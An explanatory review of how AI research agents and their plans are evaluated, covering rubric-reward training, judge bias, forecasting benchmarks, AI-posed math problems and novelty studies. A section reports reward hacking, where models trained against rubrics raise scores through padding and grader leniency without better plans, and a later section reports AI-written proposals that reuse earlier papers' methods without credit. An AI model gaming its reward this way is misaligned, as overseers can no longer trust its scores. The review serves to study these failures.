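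The team trained a separate version for each field and had a jury of three stronger models grade the results. Scores rose by 12 to 22 per cent in relative terms, but the absolute gains were modest. The average share of checklist items met rose from 25.6 to 31.4 per cent in machine learning (a little over half an item more per plan), from 27.3 to 30.6 per cent on the arXiv problems, and from 39.6 to 45.0 per cent in medicine.

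The version trained on medical papers did better on the arXiv problems (32.1 per cent) than the version trained on arXiv papers. Goel and colleagues infer that the models learned what makes research plans good in general. That seems right, and the result also suggests that the training taught little about any particular field.

### What experts preferred

A rubric score is useful only if better plans get higher scores. To test this, the team recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare pairs of plans for 100 goals, with one plan in each pair from before training and one from after. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes each, for a total of 225 hours.

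The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of judgements. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a clear plan with minor mistakes that a graduate student could mostly follow. They also rated 84 per cent of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, which is reassuring because a language model wrote the items.

When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. This is not stronger evidence than the 70 per cent figure, because if each expert independently had a 70 per cent chance of preferring the trained model on each goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses (100 × 0.7³ and 100 × 0.3³).

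The experts preferred the trained model's plans for meeting the stated requirements (77 per cent of judgements), soundness (73 per cent) and likelihood of leading to good results (73 per cent). They preferred them in fewer than half of judgements on clarity of execution (44 per cent) and feasibility (36 per cent). Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated.

The ICML 2026 version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6 per cent of goals.

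This is good evidence that rubric training improved machine-learning plans in experts' judgment. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' view of which would lead to better results is a prediction. No expert study covered medicine or the arXiv problems.

### How far scores depend on the judge

Different judges can give the same plans very different scores. The table shows the percentage of rubric items that each of the three jury models counted as satisfied on the machine-learning problems.

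| Model that wrote the plans | Claude-4-Sonnet as judge | Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge | GPT-5-Thinking as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B, before training | 23.2 | 35.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, after training | 30.2 | 40.9 | 23.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 36.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |

All three judges rank these four models in the same order, so the scores carry information about which model plans better. The gaps between their scores are less reliable. GPT-5-Thinking scored its own plans 15 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B's, while the other two judges scored them 6 or 7 points higher.

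Human experts were far more lenient. They counted about 80 per cent of items as satisfied in the trained model's plans, often giving credit for items a plan addressed imperfectly. When most experts accepted an item, the individual AI judges agreed only 22 to 49 per cent of the time.

Goel and colleagues also asked the three judges, like the experts, which plan they preferred overall. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts on 75 per cent of pairs, Gemini on 74 per cent and Claude on 50 per cent. On the arXiv and medical problems, Claude preferred the trained model's plan less than 30 per cent of the time, although its rubric scores for the trained models had gone up. Claude agreed least with the experts, so this may be weak evidence, but it makes the gains outside machine learning less certain.

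Mishra and colleagues later tried AInstein's loop of drafting and criticism on the same 2,645 problems. The critic had no access to the rubric, so it wrote ten criteria for each problem. They report that Qwen-3-30B, with this loop and no extra training, beat the version that Goel and colleagues had trained. The scores were 0.331 against 0.314 in machine learning, 0.348 against 0.306 on the arXiv problems, and 0.474 against 0.449 in biomedicine.

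However, these scores appear to come from different judges. GPT-OSS-120B graded the loop's plans, while the trained model's three scores almost exactly match the earlier jury's averages.

Changing the judge can shift scores by more than these margins. Mishra and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B's biomedical plans, written without the loop, scored 0.387 with the jury and 0.594 with their judge. They seem to have swapped the jury's scores for the two sets of problems, since its published averages are 0.487 for medicine and 0.387 for the arXiv problems. After correction, their judge's scores are higher than the jury's by about 0.11 in biomedicine and 0.10 on the arXiv problems, still more than twice the loop's largest lead.

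If the new judge raised the trained model's scores by as much, its plans would have the higher scores in all three fields. The increase might be smaller, because GPT-OSS-120B was grading its own plans and may favour them. To tell which method is better, the same judge would have to grade both sets of plans.

### What happens when the solver sees the rubric

Mishra and colleagues also showed the real rubric to the solver and its critic. With GPT-OSS-120B writing and judging throughout, scores rose by 24.3 points in machine learning, 26.1 on the arXiv problems and 22.6 in biomedicine. Without the rubric, the better versions of the loop added only 2 to 4 points.

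To see why, Mishra and colleagues compared the critic's own criteria with the real rubric items in machine learning. The critic's criteria covered about 70 per cent of them. Most of the rest were specific to the problem, such as a named technique or a test on a particular benchmark. The researchers treat this gap as a limit on what models can do from memory. It is also a limit of the rubric, because a plan that omits one paper's chosen technique isn't necessarily worse.

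Other rubric items are too easy to guess. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify items that anyone could infer from the goal alone. By the model's count, these were 31 per cent of the items in the machine-learning part of ResearchPlanGen and 34 per cent in the arXiv part. A plan can earn these marks largely by restating the goal in more detail.

By these figures, roughly three in ten items in the machine-learning rubrics repeat the goal, and another three are specific to the paper. The remaining four, which are the best test of planning, are things a competent planner could think of unprompted.

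Wang and colleagues reduced the repetition by writing each question only from a paper's aims and background, and choosing the items that best captured its method and experiments. Only 3.7 per cent of the items in their main dataset could be inferred from the question. But items drawn from the method are more likely to require the published approach. With the same judge, GPT-5.1 scored 62 per cent on ResearchPlanGen's machine-learning problems and 37 per cent on *PaperGym*'s test of new methods. The lower score could mean that the new test is harder to pass by paraphrasing the question, or that it is harder to pass with a different method.

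### Satisfying a rubric without a working plan

A model trained against a rubric for long enough can learn to raise its score without improving its plans, which is called *reward hacking*. Goel and colleagues saw signs of this after about 120 training steps. Scores from the model's own frozen copy kept rising, but Claude's scores no longer rose as fast. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the frozen copy, a weaker grader, may have wrongly rewarded. The team therefore used the version from step 100.

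In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how graders make mistakes. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, and found 53,447 cases in which the training grader accepted a rubric item as met but three stronger judges all rejected it. These cases were of three kinds, which were about equally common. Suppose a rubric item for the baker's experiment requires her to take both lots of flour from the same sack and to keep the water constant. A grader might accept a plan that mentions only the sack, assume that she would keep the water constant without the plan mentioning it, or accept a general remark about careful measurement.

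This problem was much worse with a weak grader. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the share of newly accepted medical items that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A Qwen model of the same size and family as the one in ResearchPlanGen was the most lenient grader in the comparison, wrongly accepting 31 per cent of all science items. Goel and colleagues had noticed this kind of leniency and told their grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it, which made the grader stricter.

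A better grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Even with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Experts preferred the trained plans in ResearchPlanGen overall, but those plans were also more complex, a milder form of the same tradeoff.

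Researchers have proposed several remedies for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the list the model trains against keeps changing. It measures reward hacking by checking whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores widens, because a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods do not fix faults in the rubric itself, and tries to repair them before training starts.

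A rubric is good at rewarding a plan for including what it needs, such as a control, a baseline or a stopping rule. It is much worse at rewarding a central idea that turns out to be true, because the grader has only the text to go on. For example, the reference solutions summarise published research, yet when Claude graded them, they satisfied only 24 per cent of the rubric items, compared with 30 per cent for the plans of a trained model with just 4 billion parameters. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details, so the low score reflects how they were written rather than whether the research worked.

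*scBench-Long* (2026) compared rubric scores with correct results on long analyses of data from individual cells. A program checked each agent's final answer, and LLM judges scored each run against a rubric. Of 1,068 runs, 1,066 earned some rubric credit, but only 125 reached the correct answer. Successful runs averaged 76 per cent on the rubric and failed runs 59 per cent, so runs with high scores were more likely to be correct. But even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, fewer than half were correct.

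## Letting agents choose the questions

AInstein and ResearchPlanGen give the model a problem, but researchers also have to find problems, which can be harder. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says that the key step in modern research is often identifying the big motivating question. He adds that mathematicians also value a result for the new questions it raises, so the solution to a famous problem can disappoint them if it raises none.

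When an agent picks its own question, testers have no published answer to compare its work with. They can wait to see which questions people go on to study, or ask a judge whether the agent's question is good.

### Forecasting what a field will publish

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' research proposals with what people published next. The agents wrote their proposals from the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025. The fields were machine-learning systems (making models faster and cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment responds to actions) and automated research. The proposals were compared with 11,566 papers that appeared between January and August 2026, ranging from 1,136 in automated research to 5,188 in machine-learning systems.

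Forecasting is an attractive test because nobody has to write an answer key, and a model trained before 2026 can't have seen the answers. Testers can also repeat the test every year with a later cutoff.

Each agent receives a written definition of its field and has 20 steps to search the frozen collection, read abstracts, plan and revise a draft. It then submits one proposal. In the simplest condition, it gets no further guidance. In the others, it gets an assigned topic, a list of the field's most common tasks and methods in 2025, or a topic plus access to earlier agents' proposals. Six language models each wrote 300 proposals for each field under each condition, and further runs brought the total to more than 90,000.

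### Scoring the citations

The first score measures whether agents build on the same earlier work as people do. Let *C*(*h*) be the papers in the frozen collection that a human paper *h* cites, and *C*(*a*) those that a proposal *a* cites. Their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of sources they share divided by the number that either of them cites:

$$J(h,a) = \frac{|C(h) \cap C(a)|}{|C(h) \cup C(a)|}$$

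Zhong and colleagues find the most similar human paper for each proposal and average those similarities, which gives $J_{A \to H}$. They then find the most similar proposal for each human paper and average again, which gives $J_{H \to A}$. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$M_{\text{cite}} = \frac{2\,J_{A \to H}\,J_{H \to A}}{J_{A \to H} + J_{H \to A}}$$

Suppose people publish two papers on bread next year. One is about flour and cites sources 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other is about ovens and cites sources 5 and 6. Two agents each write a proposal about flour, one citing sources 1 and 2 and the other citing sources 2 and 3. Each proposal cites two of the flour paper's four sources, a similarity of 0.5, so $J_{A \to H}$ is 0.5. Matching papers to proposals instead, the flour paper's best match is 0.5 and the oven paper's is 0, so $J_{H \to A}$ is their average, 0.25. The harmonic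 mean of the two scores is 0.33.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so agents can't score well if their proposals all fall in one small part of the field, even if every proposal looks like a real paper.

### Scoring the ideas

For the second score, a language model summarises each abstract in five slots: the type of contribution (such as a method or a dataset), the problem, the motivation, the proposed approach and the research plan. A search program finds the five proposals most similar to each human paper, and an LLM judge compares them with the paper slot by slot. A slot counts as covered if at least one of the five proposals matches the paper on it, so one proposal may cover the problem and another the approach.

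Some agreements mean more than others. Two papers in a field often have the same motivation but rarely the same approach, so each slot *i* gets a weight that depends on its rarity:

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of human papers that agree on that slot with at least one of their five nearest human neighbours. In machine-learning systems, 28.3 per cent of papers share their problem with a neighbour, which gives a weight of 1.8. Only 4.0 per cent share their approach, which gives a weight of 4.6. The weight is 1.2 for motivation and 3.8 for the research plan. Contribution type has a weight close to zero, because nearly every paper shares it with a neighbour.

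The score for one human paper is the weighted share of its slots that the proposals cover, where $m_i$ is 1 for a covered slot and 0 otherwise:

$$s(h) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The idea-matching score is the average of *s* over all the human papers. Approach and plan together carry almost three-quarters of the weight, so a paper scores only about 0.27 if the proposals cover everything about it except those two.

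As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues score the 2026 papers against one another in the same way. Averaged over the four fields, the papers cover only about 12 per cent of one another's ideas, so human researchers seldom share an approach either.

The judge agreed fairly well with people. Three annotators compared 40 pairs of summaries, and the judge agreed with their majority on 87.5 per cent of decisions about the problem and about the approach. Agreement was lower on research plans (72.5 per cent) and motivations (70 per cent). The same judge assesses human papers and proposals, so if it is generally too strict or too lenient, much of that bias should cancel out in the comparison.

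### How far the agents fell short

The agents scored nearly 5 per cent on citations, compared with almost 19 per cent for the human papers, and about 2 per cent on ideas, compared with 12 per cent. They therefore reached about 26 per cent of the human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. No model reached half the human level on either score, in any field or condition.

The human level has some built-in advantages. Each human paper can match any of 1,135 to 5,187 others, while a set of proposals contains 300. Authors could read one another's new work during 2026, which the agents could not, and a research group may publish several related papers in one year.

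Zhong and colleagues tested whether the number of proposals mattered by having two of the models write as many as there were human papers, 3.8 to 17 times the usual number. Scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the number of proposals explains little of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that they can't correct for what human authors read during 2026, and they treat the human level as a reference line rather than a fair comparison.

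Most of the six models are also small or inexpensive, and the agents had only 20 steps. They read only abstracts, which leave out the details and failures that often suggest the next experiment. The results cover only agents like these, and a stronger model that spent days on full papers might do better.

### Common topics, different approaches

For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhong and colleagues labelled every proposal and paper in automated research by the task it addressed and the method it used. When the agents could choose freely, they concentrated on a few subjects. They used 36 different task labels, while the human papers used 200. The agents' ten most common task labels made up 94 per cent of their total, compared with 44 per cent for the human papers. Building benchmarks accounted for 27 per cent of the agents' method labels and 7 per cent of the human ones.

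Assigning agents topics and showing them one another's proposals largely fixed this. The agents' proposals then covered the tasks that accounted for about 94 per cent of the human task labels, and the methods that accounted for 91 per cent of the human method labels. However, they covered only half of the human combinations of task and method, and their idea-matching scores barely changed.

With assigned topics in machine-learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem in 1.8 per cent of human papers and the approach in 0.1 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most ideas of the six models, reached 10.0 per cent for problems and 0.9 per cent for approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a research direction into a concrete approach, rather than finding the direction.

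That is only partly right. Human papers also match one another much more often on problems (28.3 per cent) than on approaches (4.0 per cent), so agents should be judged against those figures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 6 per cent of the human level on problems and 3 per cent on approaches, and Llama 4 Scout reached about 35 and 22 per cent. The gap between agents and humans is therefore already large for problems, and it is wider for approaches. The agents worked on the field's general topics, but they seldom chose the same specific problems as people and hardly ever took the same approach.

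In one example, the judge found that a proposal by the model Qwen3.8-27B had the same problem and motivation as a 2026 paper but a different approach. A small device can't keep all the parts of a mixture-of-experts network, called experts, in fast memory, so it wastes time fetching them from storage. The paper retrains the router, the component that picks the experts, to favour those it used recently. The proposal leaves the network unchanged and tries to predict from the subject of the user's prompt which experts to fetch early.

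In another proposal, the same model suggested retraining only the router so that it reuses experts, which matched the human paper on every slot shown. The model may have forecast the idea, or it may have seen the paper in training, since the model was released in August 2026. The unmatched idea isn't obviously worse than this one, which people happened to publish.

### Why older models matched more

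Two of the six models can't have seen any 2026 paper, because Llama 4 Scout's training data end in August 2024 and those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 end in February 2025. These two reached 26 per cent of the human level on ideas, while the four newer models reached 14 per cent. If contamination were helping the newer models, they should have matched more human ideas than the older two.

A second check used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data end in March 2026. Relative to the human level, it matched ideas from January to March better than later ones in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Contamination therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

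Most of the older pair's lead comes from Llama 4 Scout, so the finding does not mean that older models are generally better forecasters. The table gives each model's idea matching, averaged over the four fields, in the condition where agents could read earlier proposals. It also gives the average overall rating that human experts, reviewing blind, gave a sample of the model's proposals from the other three conditions.

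| Source | Released | Ideas matched (%) | Expert rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 2026 | 12.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 1.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | July 2026 | 1.3 | 46.9 |

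Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is nine months newer. The models rank in almost opposite orders on the two scores. Experts gave the worst ratings to the model that matched the most human ideas and the best ratings to the one that matched the fewest.

Six models are too few to establish a rule, and each rating is based on only 16 proposals. One possible explanation is that the judge is instructed to ignore differences in the level of detail, so a vague proposal may match a precise paper, while a proposal that specifies a different mechanism can't. Whatever the reason, the matching score is a poor guide to which model produces the better ideas.

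### Does matching punish originality?

An agent gets no credit for an idea nobody else thought of, however good it is. When a field is following a fashion, agents score better on the test if they follow it too.

Zhong and colleagues reply that they use "taste" descriptively. Their test measures whether agents anticipate what a community will choose to study, whether or not the community chose well, and they say that a low score need not mean low quality. This answers the objection, but it also means that the score does not measure quality.

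They also use the blind review to argue that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026, and each document received two reviews. In the judge's opinion, half of the proposals overlapped with a human paper.

The unmatched proposals did score lowest on expected success, with reviewers giving them 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 54 for the matched proposals and 71 for the human papers. Feasibility scores followed the same order, at 61, 66 and 75. But the unmatched and matched proposals scored almost the same on contribution (45.1 and 45.5) and overall rating (37.9 and 39.2).

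The difference between matched and unmatched proposals is small. Reviewers chose one of five levels for expected success, and the gap of 7.6 points is less than a third of a level. The gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 96 reviews and two reviews of the same document are hardly independent.

The abstracts that reviewers read are a likely cause of the much larger gap between proposals and human papers. As in AInstein's tournament, the abstracts of finished papers often report that the method worked, which makes success look likely. Reviewers also identified 86 per cent of the proposals, and 39 per cent of the human papers, as AI-generated, so the review was only partly blind. This may have lowered the proposals' scores, but it can't explain the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, because reviewers recognised both equally often.

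In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals overlapped less with the literature up to 2025 than the human papers did (4 to 6 per cent against 10), so the unmatched proposals were not simply old ideas the field had already used up. The review is fair evidence that the average unmatched proposal was not an excellent idea that the field had missed. It can't rule out that a few were, because one excellent idea would barely change an average over 48 proposals, and reviewers from the same community may share its blind spots. How reliably reviewers recognise new ideas is a separate problem.

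### 665 problems in differential geometry

The alternative to a forecast is to ask experts about the questions directly, as Chen and Jiang (2026) did in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* for differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One language model wrote each problem, and another checked that it was not a known theorem, had no answer in the literature, was suitable for senior mathematicians and made logical sense. The first model revised the problem until the second approved it. Chen and Jiang asked for five problems in each of 200 research directions, 1,000 in total, and report 665.

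They state that human verification found many of the problems to be "unknown to experts" and of unique research value. They don't say how many people did the checking, how many problems were checked, or what share passed.

They do print two problems in full, and say that, as far as they know, nobody has studied either. Both concern *exotic spheres*, which are spaces that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary sphere of the same dimension. Such spheres first appear in seven dimensions.

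The first problem is about the *soul* of a space. Some curved spaces extend to infinity but have a finite core, called the soul, that determines their overall shape. For example, the soul of an endless cylinder is a circle. The underlying theorem applies to spaces with nonnegative curvature, which excludes saddle shapes. The problem is to determine whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of such a space and, if so, the minimum number of extra dimensions the space needs.

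Mathematicians have long known the answer in seven dimensions. *Moduli spaces of nonnegative sectional curvature and non-unique souls* (Belegradek, Kwasik and Schultz, 2009) describes exotic 7-spheres that are souls of a space with three extra dimensions, and calls the example well known. The minimum, one extra dimension, is also easy to find. Some exotic 7-spheres have nonnegative curvature, and extending one along a straight line, as a circle is extended into a cylinder, gives a space whose soul is that sphere.

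The problem also rests on a mistaken assumption, that a space built over an exotic sphere must have that sphere as its soul. Belegradek and colleagues point out that an exotic 7-sphere with three extra dimensions is smoothly the same space as an ordinary 7-sphere with three extra dimensions, so its soul can be the ordinary sphere. This leaves a narrower question about twisted versions of the construction and about higher dimensions.

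The second problem is stronger. It concerns the collection of all ways to give a sphere nonnegative curvature. The question is whether this collection has a different structure for exotic spheres than for ordinary ones, and in particular whether it can have more separate pieces for an exotic sphere.

Goodman (2021), in *Moduli spaces of nonnegatively curved metrics on exotic spheres*, proved that in seven dimensions the collection has infinitely many pieces for every such sphere, exotic or ordinary. Goodman uses a slightly different rule from the problem's for when two curvatures count as the same, but the result makes it unlikely that counting pieces will distinguish the spheres in that dimension. Goodman does not address the full comparison, so that question may be new, although closely related questions are not.

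"Unknown to experts" therefore means only that the people who looked at a problem did not recognise an answer. One may still exist, as it does for the first problem in seven dimensions. Even an open problem may not be worth solving. Researchers who instead collect open questions that mathematicians have posed in papers at least know that someone wanted the answer.

Chen and Jiang concede that their 665 problems are "not so exciting", and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture. That is a harsh standard, since few problems posed by people meet it either. It would be more useful to know how the problems compare with those a good doctoral supervisor gives students.

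### Questions scored by language models

Research questions can also be too vague to answer. To address this, *FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) has the agent complete a form for each question, called a Research Question Certificate. It covers definitions, assumptions, a proposed mechanism, an unresolved tension, a hypothesis, the smallest test that could settle it, and what to conclude if the test fails. For the baker's question, the agent would have to explain how cold flour could make bread flatter, and state that the hypothesis is wrong if warm and cold flour give loaves of equal height.

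Wang tested FirstResearch on ten topics, all about language-model agents, against three simpler methods that imitate published research systems. The four systems produced 40 sets of questions and plans, which a DeepSeek model scored from 0 to 5 on derivation from first principles, falsifiability, clarity of mechanism, novelty and ease of experiment. FirstResearch averaged 4.76, and the best alternative averaged 4.32. A Gemini model rescored the same 40 sets and ranked the four systems in the same order, but no human expert judged any of them.

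The two judges' scores were strongly correlated (0.87), which shows that they reward similar things, but not that those things make a good question. An experiment with parts of the system removed suggests that the judges were largely rewarding the form of the packages. Without the certificate, the score fell from 4.80 to 0.92, far below the simpler methods, which all scored above 4 with the second judge. The judges probably marked down packages for lacking the sections on mechanism and falsification that the scoring criteria require, since the questions themselves are unlikely to have become so much worse.

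The form also influences which questions the agent asks. When a certificate seems weak, an automatic check requests changes. It looks for thresholds, interactions and failure conditions, among other things. One topic was when an agent should learn a new skill instead of combining those it has. FirstResearch turned this into a question about the "critical overlap ratio" above which combining skills works worse. That question is easier to test than the original, but nothing in the topic suggested that such a threshold exists.

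Wang describes the results as preliminary and claims only that the certificate makes questions easier to audit. This claim is reasonable, because a scientist who can see the assumptions behind a question can reject a bad question before spending weeks on it. It would take expert review or completed experiments to find out whether the certificate leads to better questions.

### Agents that study their own questions

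Fujimura let agents carry out the research as well. In the five unfiltered runs, the agent first listed recent technologies and worked out what each made newly possible. It then looked for people outside computer science who could now answer a question that had been out of reach. It wrote at least a dozen candidate questions and discarded any that lacked suitable public data, had answers that followed from their definitions, or had been covered by earlier work. A second model criticised the top five before the agent chose.

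The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. Their final choices were sensible but similar. Four of the five papers used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images that an AI model produces for each place and year. One was about whether these summaries can detect changes in tree cover, and two were about wetlands in the United States. The agents could not see each other's work, yet the same satellite dataset appeared in all five technology lists, and each agent's first written idea was about heat.

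Fujimura attributes part of this clustering to the procedure, since few recent technologies have both open data and a public record to check against. But the agents in IdeaTaste that chose freely also concentrated on a few subjects, even though their instructions were quite different, so the models probably contribute too.

The instructions seem to affect what agents propose. Over 13 earlier runs, Fujimura repeatedly revised them and recorded the agents' proposals. When the field was computer science, seven of one agent's 15 candidates concerned compression, storage or caching. The run had tight limits on storage and computing, and the agent had apparently taken its topics from them. Fujimura then removed the field, told the agent not to derive topics from those limits, and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data. In the next run, with the same model, 14 of 15 candidates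 were about societal problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the shift was large. An agent that chooses its own question may still be choosing within an area that a person set with one sentence.

Only AI models have judged the five papers. Two models each reviewed every paper twice. On five-point scales, their average scores were 3.2 and 3.4 for the research questions and 3.0 and 2.2 for the papers' novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model considered the main answer partly predictable from how the agent had designed the study.

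The criticism before each study improved the design but did not lead the agent to choose a different question in any of the five runs. The critic raised between 21 and 26 points per run, and the agents accepted most of them. In one run, for example, the agent switched its reference data from a classified map to farmers' declarations, because calibrating and checking against the same map would have hidden the map's errors. Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is not already determined by the study's design.

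## How novelty is judged, before and after ideas are carried out

Nobody can compare an idea with all earlier work, and even a reviewer who has read an earlier source containing the idea may not recognise it in different words. People who test research agents therefore compare ideas with a smaller body of work, and often call the result novelty.

### What testers compare ideas with

Suppose the baker asks an agent how to keep her winter loaves from coming out flat, and it suggests mixing the dough with warm water. Her own page recommends warming the flour, so the suggestion is *different from one paper*. The agent then searches a database of baking articles, reads the ten most relevant and finds no mention of warm water, so the suggestion is also *different from the retrieved papers*. But the suggestion isn't *new to the field*, because old baking manuals recommend warm water in cold weather.

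An idea that is new to the field passes both of the easier comparisons, but so can one that is decades old. AInstein's count of "novel and valid" solutions uses the first comparison, and the AI Scientist's mistake about micro-batching came from relying on the second. Expert opinion has a similar limit because experts compare an idea with the papers they remember, though these are usually a better selection than a search engine's.

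### A blind comparison from 2024

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from people and from a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural-language processing to write one idea each about new ways of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the source. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

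The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when the team averaged the reviews of each idea or compared each reviewer's own scores. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance. Overall ratings were almost equal (4.85 against 4.68).

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The agent, by contrast, wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic and submitted the ones it rated best. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, however, and the agent repeated itself more as it went on.

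A language model chose those favourites by comparing ideas in pairs. It picked the accepted paper 71 per cent of the time when given one accepted and one rejected conference submission. Its training data may have included some of these decisions, because the conference announced them before the model's training cutoff. The model was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, when separating the ideas that the study's reviewers rated highest from those they rated lowest.

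The reviewers did only slightly better by the same measure. Si and colleagues split them into two groups, and one group's scores distinguished the ideas the other group ranked best from those it ranked worst 56 per cent of the time. For complete papers at two conferences, the figures were 66 and 72 per cent. With so few ideas, the model's 53 per cent and the reviewers' 56 per cent are too close to distinguish, so the study can't show that a typical reviewer judges ideas better than the model does. The average over hundreds of reviews is more reliable than any single review, but it measures only how new the ideas seemed to reviewers. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea was not new, while in the rest, reviewers may have relied on memory.

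### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 of these ideas, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. Participants chose their preferred topics and received an idea at random, so nobody could pick the more promising ones. They had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the method. The work took 103 hours on average. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

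| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The agent's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower on all four afterward. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the agent's scores fell further is much stronger, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation between good and bad ideas. The agent's advantage therefore disappeared, but this doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

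The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. Some wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see the results, which were often poor. One of the agent's methods, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

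Impractical plans explain a little more of the drop in the agent's scores. Six of the agent's ideas, and none of the human ones, called for human judges, whom the participants replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. One of the six was to adapt a model's answers to different cultures, and the first reviewers had found it exciting in large part because it included a study with native speakers. But the scores of the agent's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues left out all six.

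Careless work on the agent's ideas is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Participants with AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours versus 113), but they were somewhat more familiar with their topics.

The drop in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what earlier papers contain. A finished paper may make the method more concrete, and so easier to recognise from earlier work. Or reviewers who are disappointed by the results may lower all their scores. In the 2024 study, novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72, so reviewers may not separate the two very well.

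On most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The agent's ideas that seemed most exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting than its others afterwards. All the ideas concerned prompting and the agent used a 2024 model, so the drop in scores may be a different size in other fields or with newer systems. But anyone reviewing untested ideas has to guess their results, including the experts in AInstein, who found the machine's solutions more original than the human ones.

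### Looking for copies

Reviewers who score ideas for novelty may not look for an earlier paper with the same method. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for one, giving them 50 AI-written documents and telling them to presume plagiarism. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals made with the code from the 2024 study, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist.

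The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors to check the overlap. The authors confirmed it in 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent). Including documents for which the authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36 per cent). The experts rated only two documents as completely original.

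The confirmed cases included three of the ten AI Scientist papers and two of the four examples from the 2024 study, which Si and colleagues had presumably chosen as good ones.

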